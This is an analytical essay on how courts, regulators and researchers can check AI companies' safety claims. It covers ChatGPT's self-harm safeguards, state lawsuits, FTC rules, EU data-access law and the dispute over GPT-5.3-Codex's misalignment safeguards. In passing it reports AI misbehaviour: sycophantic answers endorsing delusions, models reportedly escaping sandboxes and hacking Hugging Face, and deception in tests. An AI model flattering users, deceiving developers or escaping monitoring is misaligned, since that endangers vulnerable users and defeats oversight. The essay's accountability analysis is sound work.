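Most of these tests used short exchanges, and OpenAI had admitted before October that its safeguards work best in those. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, lists its existing measures. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm. A second program blocked answers that broke the rules, and ChatGPT referred people to crisis lines. OpenAI also warned in the post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might mention a hotline when someone first talks of suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also acknowledged that the blocking program sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

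A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had given a milder account. It wrote that its GPT-4o model had fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", but called such instances rare. In the same post, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which it presented as a way to help people stay in control of their time. It did not mention that its safeguards were weakest in long sessions.

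The word "rare" may have been accurate but still misleading. Suppose that 99% of conversations are short and one in 1,000 of those goes wrong, while the other 1% are long and one in ten of those goes wrong. The overall failure rate is about 0.2%, but half of the failures happen in the long conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about wanting to die would be much more likely than the average user to experience a failure.

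In October OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long and difficult conversations. OpenAI does not say whether the figure applies to each answer or to each whole conversation. If each answer had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a conversation with 50 risky turns would have a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. If the figure instead means that 95% of whole conversations were free of failures, the result is far better. The company has since worked on test methods that simulate long conversations. In a later post about recognising context, OpenAI calls detecting risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

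Outsiders could simulate long conversations too, but paying people to write hundreds of messages is expensive, and messages written by another model are unrealistic. Outsiders also lack a record of how these conversations go with real users over months. The first such record to receive wide attention came from a lawsuit.

### The Raine case and what a court can obtain

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. Ars Technica reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations also in August, writing that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to share more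 right away instead of waiting for its next major update.

The count comes from one side in a dispute, and it would include every time ChatGPT urged Raine to call a crisis line as well as any answers that encouraged him. Someone would have to read the conversations in full to tell how many there were of each, and whether the answers got worse over the months. Even then, a court would have to decide separately whether the answers contributed to his death.

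The parents could give this figure at the start of the case because they had the conversations. They depend on discovery to learn what happened at OpenAI. Discovery is the stage before a trial in which each party can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can penalise a company for ignoring a valid discovery request, but not for ignoring a researcher's email.

In a case like this one, the company's copy of the chat logs may be more informative than the user's. It could show which model wrote each answer, whether the blocking program examined it, what severity score the program gave, and whether any employee saw the conversation. A black-box tester never sees these records, which would be direct evidence of whether a safeguard existed and was on.

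Internal messages can establish what OpenAI knew and when. In August 2025, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If its staff had found this out the week before, the company told the public promptly, but if they had known for a year, its earlier assurances look much worse. A few dated emails might show when staff learned of the problem, which no test of the model can do.

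Sworn testimony is useful when the documents are ambiguous. A lawyer can ask an engineer why the company chose a particular threshold, what the alternatives were, and who objected. The engineer may have forgotten or give a guarded answer, but lying under oath is a crime. The lawyer can also confront the engineer with documents, which a journalist usually cannot do.

Discovery could also provide information missing from the October figures. To calculate a fall of 65%, OpenAI must have estimated the rate of undesired answers before and after the update. A court could order the company to produce both estimates, the samples behind them and the taxonomies. The court in the Raine case seems unlikely to do so, because Raine died months before OpenAI released GPT-5. His conversations are evidence about the safeguards of early 2025 and cannot show whether the October update worked. Someone harmed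 after the update would have a stronger argument that the October estimates are relevant.

Lawsuits also start with the worst outcomes, so the logs in them don't show how often ChatGPT fails, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any documents. Still, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) counts dozens of private suits. OpenAI has written that a court coordinated some of the mental health cases into a single proceeding in California. This should save each family from fighting separately for the same records.

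### The suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection laws without waiting for an injured customer to sue, and can often demand documents before filing a case. By June 2026 a group of them was investigating OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a subpoena to the company. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) reports that the New York attorney general's demands covered sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI had released an update that led GPT-4o to endorse users' delusions, which it withdrew after four days. Adler writes that the company later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy, although such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

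On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Altman of concealing serious risks, suppressing internal warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The complaint runs to more than 80 pages and ten counts, PPC Land (2026) reports. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that the complaint uses Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors. Florida also has a separate criminal investigation, opened after prosecutors read ChatGPT logs that no researcher could have obtained, those of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025.

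Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans". Texas also sued that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

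These are all allegations. In a complaint, the plaintiff presents what it believes it can prove and chooses the most damaging examples. Attorneys general are elected in most states and can gain publicity by suing an unpopular company. But attorneys general from both parties have sued (Arizona's is a Democrat), and those who have used their subpoena powers may have learned more than they have made public.

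OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It cited parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to a user's age. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits. It wants states to set policies for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. In its June statement to the Associated Press, it said that it estimates users' ages and does not allow advertising aimed at children.

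The reply has some merit. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes fail terribly even if its makers are careful, so a collection of tragedies does not prove carelessness. But several of these protections are recent. In late August 2025, four months after Raine's death, OpenAI was still promising to introduce parental controls "soon". Recent protections are relevant to whether a court should order the company to change the product now, but much less to whether its earlier statements were true when it made them.

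### How consumer law tests a safety statement

A state that sues over deception can compare what OpenAI told customers with what it knew, without having to settle whether ChatGPT is safe in general. At the federal level, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains that the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

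That last requirement is the most useful one for checking mitigation claims. Researchers who doubt that bad answers fell by 65% would need the logs to measure the rate themselves. The FTC could instead ask for the evidence OpenAI held on 27 October 2025. If that evidence was weak, the claim could be unlawful even if nobody established the true rate.

OpenAI's October percentages would probably pass, judging by what it has published. The company had several kinds of measurements, called its results estimates and listed some of their weaknesses. Altman's statement that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" is easier to challenge. A reasonable reader might take it to mean that vulnerable users were no longer at much risk, but the figures show only that bad answers fell, not how many remained. OpenAI could respond that "mitigate" only means "reduce", and a court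 might agree.

Omissions could matter more than either statement. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for families while knowing that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, a state could argue that it left out something parents would have wanted to know. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, a violation of Florida's law is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, and each one can cost up to $10,000. Much of the case would then depend on the dates of the internal messages.

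Section 5 also covers unfair practices, which do not have to involve a false statement but are harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. ChatGPT's benefits to millions of other users would count in OpenAI's favor.

A law that punishes false claims might lead companies to make fewer specific claims, because publishing a percentage could prompt a subpoena, while a statement like "We care deeply about safety" is almost impossible to disprove. The rule on omissions reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's October post is far more useful to outsiders than silence would have been, and it would be bad if lawyers advised the company never to publish another.

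The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and on 14 October it sent the first two civil investigative demands. These work like subpoenas and let the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each is more than 50 pages long. They cover documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed the two companies over potential consumer-protection violations.

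The FTC has asked for marketing and safeguard records together, so it can compare public claims with private evidence, which outsiders have been unable to do. But the inquiry may be mostly about other issues. Curi describes it as a response to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and the FTC has not named the products it is examining. California's complaint over the July 2026 break-in also concerns test systems, not ChatGPT's answers to people in distress.

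The FTC also intends to send demands to outside AI organisations, and Brinsa reports that METR is one of them. An evaluator's private notes could then become evidence against the company that gave the evaluator access. This would help investigators, but a company that expects it may share less with future evaluators.

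## Researchers' legal right to platform data in the European Union

In the European Union, researchers can request a company's data before anyone has been hurt, whereas lawsuits and subpoenas usually come afterward. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being. They may also use non-public data to assess whether a company's measures to mitigate those risks work. But by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data, and it is unclear how much of any chatbot the law covers.

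### Who must share data, and by which route

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) puts the number of designated services at 28. Each must assess its systemic risks every year, act to reduce them and submit to an outside audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, but the documents put a company's claims about its safeguards in writing.

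Researchers have two routes to data. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the conditions for each.

The first route covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, but would take too long to collect by hand. Researchers apply directly to the company, and they may work for a non-profit instead of a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre that tracks these applications, researchers can live anywhere as long as they study risks in the EU. The law limits this route to research on the risks themselves and does not mention safeguards, so a company might object to a study that only tests whether its safeguards work.

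The second route is for non-public data, and its stated purposes do include assessing safeguards. Researchers apply for approval as "vetted researchers" for one project. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve them. For most of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Besides meeting the conditions above, applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the date and form of access.

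The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under an existing law) took effect. The act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), lists examples of data that researchers can request, such as what individual users saw and did, the results of tests on new features before release, and data on content moderation systems, including changelogs. A changelog could show when a company turned off or changed a safeguard.

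Regulators can also demand data for their own use and require a company to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. They can use this information only to check compliance with the law, so the public may never see it.

### The timetable and the grounds for objecting

A request for non-public data goes through up to five steps.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the company's country or to the one at home, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on.
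2. The regulator in the company's country has 80 working days to send the company a request or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes.
4. The regulator has 15 days to decide on them.
5. If the company disagrees, it has five working days to propose mediation. The regulator can decline. Otherwise the two have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last another 40. The company pays for it, and the regulator keeps the final say.

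If every step takes the maximum time, the process lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about eight months. OpenAI's October 2025 claim compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model that were seven weeks apart. A researcher can still request records of past conversations, but the findings may be about a model that few people use any more.

The company can ask for changes on only two grounds. One is that it doesn't have the data, for example because the data never existed or because encryption prevents access. The other is that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative that would still serve the research. The regulator then considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether secure access would prevent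 it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can change how researchers get access but don't automatically justify refusal. For example, the regulator could require researchers to work in a secure environment where they can analyse the data but not take copies away.

This is a sensible answer to most of the reasons AI companies give for withholding evidence, because it treats how to protect confidential information as a separate question from whether to refuse access. It has not yet been tested in a dispute. According to an analysis by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq, a company may also be able to challenge a request under Irish broadcasting law, which would add further delay.

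### What researchers had obtained by late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official confirmed at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a talk given four months later by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. Weller said that regulators had still approved no applications and often went through several rounds of questions with applicants.

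DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's refused application for data from TikTok. The researchers filed it through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator answered on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit, and found that they had failed on five of seven points, including independence from commercial interests and data security. Two members of the team had earlier taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An approval rate of zero after nearly eleven months is poor, and small research groups may decide that applying isn't worth the work. However, the first applicants under any new procedure will make mistakes, and a regulator that hands over intimate data carelessly could discredit the scheme.

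Applicants also have to request data without knowing what data exists. The delegated act requires each company to publish a catalogue of its data, including data about its safeguards, but Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and superficial. The law also doesn't define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. A researcher studying a chatbot could therefore receive a table of totals instead of conversations.

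The route to public data has been open longer, and whether an application succeeds depends heavily on the company. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The two companies may receive applications of different quality, but the Commission has separately found fault with X's procedure.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves, for instance by scraping (copying pages automatically), and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court,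 arguing that the investigation was superficial and unfair. The decision means that other companies can't use their terms of service to cancel the right to public data either. But the Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so a researcher refused access that month would have waited two years for the finding.

In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard to get. The Chinese marketplace AliExpress has made binding commitments on access.

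Researchers might get quicker results by suing. In February 2025 a Berlin court provisionally ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data about the German election campaign, and X contested the order. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act*, a survey of the law updated in October, that the courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can sue to enforce the Act alongside the Commission. Companies have sued too, mostly over their designations. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost in the General Court and have appealed. Amazon won a temporary suspension of one of its duties, but a higher court overturned it. A chatbot company that contested its designation therefore probably could not count on being allowed to withhold data during the case.

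### How far the law reaches chatbots

EU lawmakers finalised the Digital Services Act in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and did not include a category for chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* calls ChatGPT the first generative AI service subject to the EU's strictest online safety rules.

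ChatGPT fits the category because it can search the web, but much of what people do with it involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that it has 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only part of its user base there. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) had earlier proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform because it also has custom applications and long-running conversations.

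Whether the law covers ordinary chats is therefore in dispute. The Next Web argues that the designation does not reach the conversational part of ChatGPT, where emotional dependency develops. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "its related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one of these. Their reading is supported by the fact that the same model generates the answers in both the designated service and the chat function. However, they concede that OpenAI could cite Snapchat as a precedent, since the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messages. The Commission's inclusion of mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess doesn't settle the question, because the list is the same for every designated service.

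The Act is more likely to cover AI features inside other designated services. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes the Commission as saying that large AI models could fall under the Act if another designated service has integrated them. On this view, the Act covers the AI Overviews above Google's search results and Grok's public answers on X.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, filed one of the first requests for non-public data about such a feature, Google's AI Overviews. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the overview and stay on Google. AlgorithmWatch probably did not yet have access when Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that it was already using its access as a vetted researcher. Its own account describes only a request, and Weller said two weeks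 after their article that no application had succeeded.

Article 40 doesn't cover standalone chatbots that the Commission has not designated, such as Claude, even if they respond badly to users in distress. It also doesn't cover models that companies run internally, or products that other businesses build on OpenAI's API, unless those products belong to a designated service. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on model developers but doesn't give researchers a comparable right to data.

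### A worked request about self-harm

Suppose a psychologist at a European university wants to know whether ChatGPT's self-harm safeguard works in real conversations. Access to public data would be almost useless because these conversations are private. From January 2027, the psychologist could apply under Article 40(4) for non-public data about ChatGPT. They would apply to Coimisiún na Meán, either directly or through the regulator in the university's country, and would name harm to mental well-being as the systemic risk and the safeguard as the measure to assess. The table shows what they might ask OpenAI to provide.

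| Data requested | What it could show | Where the request could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts of conversations flagged for self-harm, by model version and language | Whether detection was on, and in which versions | OpenAI could argue that chats without a web search are outside the designation |
| Changelogs for the safeguard | Whether an update weakened it | Exact settings may be trade secrets or help people evade the safeguard |
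| Results of tests comparing answers with and without the safeguard | How much difference it makes | OpenAI may never have run such a test |
| Samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | How often ChatGPT answers badly, and what the detector misses | The conversations contain health data, and users may have deleted some of them |
| The same records for products built on the API | Whether the safeguard covers them | These products are not part of the designated service |

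If the psychologist's request fails, the most likely reason is the scope of the designation. To reduce that risk, the psychologist could start with conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, for example when someone asked about suicide methods or looked for a crisis line. The designation clearly covers these conversations, and failures in them could be very dangerous. But this narrower study would miss many of the long, intimate conversations where OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can weaken.

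Privacy is a serious obstacle, but it shouldn't rule out access. The delegated act gives a company a legal basis for sharing sensitive personal data once it has received a reasoned request, so OpenAI could not refuse just by saying that privacy law forbids sharing the data. The psychologist would still have to identify a legal basis for using the data, assess the risks to users and show that a secure environment was ready. The DSA Observatory team failed to meet the security requirement, and conversations about suicide are more sensitive than most TikTok data.

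Even with approval, the psychologist would have trouble measuring what the detector misses. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If its detector catches nine in ten of these, about one unflagged message in 20,000 is a missed case, and a reader would need to go through about 200,000 to find ten. The practical solution is to run a second, independent detector over the unflagged messages and read only those it flags. The delegated act helps because it requires a secure environment to provide enough computing power for the research, and it bars companies from forbidding standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request provides for it.

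OpenAI would probably object most strongly to releasing the detector's exact thresholds. The psychologist could accept an alternative, such as the date of each change and the detector's error rates before and after it. That would answer the research question almost as well and would be of little use to someone trying to get past the safeguard.

Some questions would remain unanswered even if OpenAI handed over everything in the table. Article 40 gives access only to data, so the psychologist could not make OpenAI switch the safeguard off for an experiment. The research would have to concern risks in the EU, though the same safeguard may work worse elsewhere. The logs would rarely show what happened to a person after the conversation ended.

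If the psychologist applied in the first week of January 2027 and OpenAI used every step available to it, the data would arrive around September. An application about Claude would fail immediately, so researchers studying most chatbots depend on what companies and users choose to share.

### What companies and users share voluntarily

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers free API credit, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. This makes large black-box tests cheaper, but it doesn't let researchers see how people actually use the models.

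Companies also publish studies of how people use their products. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and a four-week trial of almost 1,000 people. They found that emotional conversations were rare overall and that the heaviest users tended to be lonelier, though this doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused their loneliness. That June, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than a tenth of these. Outsiders can't tell from that figure how often Claude should have resisted. These studies draw on far more data than academics could collect, and OpenAI let outside scientists take part in its study. But the companies control the logs, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with a different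 definition of a bad answer.

A company can also withdraw voluntary access. Twitter ended free access to its research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Platforms have restricted access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who took part in a pilot of the new rules.

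Users can share their conversations without the company's agreement. WildChat, the public collection that Sheahan and Carroll used to forecast misbehaviour, came from people who agreed to have their conversations recorded in return for free use of a chatbot. People are less likely to confide suicidal thoughts in a chatbot if they know that strangers will read the conversation. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to export and donate their existing ChatGPT histories, because the donors didn't expect an audience when they wrote. This works for any chatbot with an export function, including those the Commission has not designated.

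Donated conversations are good evidence of how a safeguard fails, but weak evidence of how often it fails when the events it covers are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so 1,000 randomly chosen donors would include only one or two such users that week. Recruiting through clinics or support groups would bring in many more relevant conversations, but researchers couldn't use them to calculate a failure rate for ordinary users. An export also contains only what the user saw, without the detector's scores or any record of human review.

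### The error in Facebook's data for Social Science One

Data that a company prepares for researchers can be wrong even when nobody intends it, and a legal right to the data doesn't remove this problem, because the company still extracts the data. Academics set up Social Science One with Facebook in 2018 to let outsiders study social media's effect on elections and democracy. Facebook gave researchers a huge dataset on the web links its users had seen and shared, and told them it covered all American users.

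In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content and found that the figures didn't match. Facebook then admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of the dataset because they had not engaged with enough political pages for it to infer their political leanings. It blamed a technical error and apologised to the researchers, some of whom had spent months or years on the data.

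The dataset's large size did not prevent bias, because the missing half differed from the half that remained. A study of how much misinformation the average American saw would have described people with a visible interest in politics instead. A similar error in chatbot data could be just as hard to notice. For example, if a company left out conversations that users had deleted, it might remove many of the most distressing ones, which would make the safeguard look better than it was.

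Giglietto found the error by comparing two sources. Researchers who obtain data under Article 40 should plan a similar comparison from the start. The delegated act entitles them to codebooks and changelogs, which should explain how the company selected the records. They can also check the totals against the company's published figures, such as OpenAI's 0.15%.

Donated conversations would allow a more direct check. The psychologist could recruit some ChatGPT users and ask them to export their histories. The regulator's request could then require OpenAI to say, with the users' consent, whether the full data it sampled from included their conversations. Ten donors would be enough to expose an error as large as Facebook's, because if half of all users were missing at random, the chance of finding all ten in the data would be about one in 1,000. Detecting smaller gaps would take more donors. By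 the rule of three, finding all of 300 donors would rule out a gap of more than about 1%, provided that they resembled other users.

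## The complaint that OpenAI broke its own safety framework

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's conduct against its published rules without any private data. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its system card. Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own safety framework required. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January, requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so Midas also alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case may become the law's first test.

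### The disputed wording and its two readings

The disputed rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table in the framework lists the risks of such a model in one column and the safeguards in the next.

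The safeguards column includes the instruction to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are precautions against a model that works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. According to the risk column, models able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the phrase on which OpenAI relies. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

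The complaint depends on five premises.

1. GPT-5.3-Codex counts as High for cybersecurity. Both sides accept this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company explains that it had no definitive evidence, but that the model passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so it applied the rating as a precaution.
2. OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally. The framework does not define "large-scale", but the card describes a large monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through standard tools.
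3. A High rating is enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI denies this.
4. The safeguards in place fell short. OpenAI concedes much of this in the card. Its monitoring reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so it could not prevent harm in the way that the framework's formal report on safeguards would need to show. OpenAI adds that the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.
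5. The law bound OpenAI to this particular document. This is less certain than it first seems, because OpenAI later named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

OpenAI's defence is that the safeguards apply only to a model that combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

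Midas's reading fits the framework's text better than OpenAI's. The instruction in the safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. A separate table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when an autonomous model is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity instruction would add very little. At least one outsider had read the instruction as Midas does long before the dispute. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though it adds the word "probably".

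That "probably" helps OpenAI's case somewhat, and so does the layout of the table. A reader could reasonably expect the safeguards in one column to address the risks in the column beside it, and the only risk there that involves a model escaping control also involves autonomy. Tying the safeguards to autonomy makes sense as policy, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to sabotage anything.

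But the framework already lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make when it argues that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. On Midas's reading, the safeguards requirement therefore still applied, but OpenAI could have met it and released the model without new technical measures by showing in a safeguards report that the model could not act alone.

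### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's second premise is difficult to check because, as the company acknowledges in the card, it lacked robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI therefore broke its framework even on the company's own reading of it. OpenAI assumed the model had a High level of hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not rule that out either.

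The published results are mixed. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". These results don't settle the matter, because the framework's definition requires a sequence of actions long enough to complete a serious attack without human direction, including tricking people where necessary.

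Mowshowitz's point about the two assumptions is still good. A company that applies a precautionary rule to one capability should explain why it applies a different rule to another, especially when the different rule saves it work. OpenAI's explanation was that its tests and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. An outsider would need the test results and the group's reasoning to judge whether that was enough.

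The argument resumed after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who asked where the safeguards were, given that OpenAI's models had reportedly operated alone for days. Those were later models, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it makes the same defence much harder to use for its successors. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its thresholds, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

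### What SB 53 requires, and who can enforce it

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

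The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's findings, points out that OpenAI wrote at the start of the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but conceded near the end that some measures might appear to fall short of its framework. A regulator could call the opening misleading, but the case for deception would be weak because OpenAI disclosed the possible shortfall in the same document.

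Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also give the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither the incident reports nor the summaries are available to the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in, because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which the attack began.

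OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August the company called for the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. The head of another AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could shield large developers from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

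Employees may be the best source of evidence under the law. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. A member of OpenAI's safety staff could therefore have told the state how the company interpreted its framework before February. The protection is narrower for other employees, and it does not give the public a right to see what whistleblowers report.

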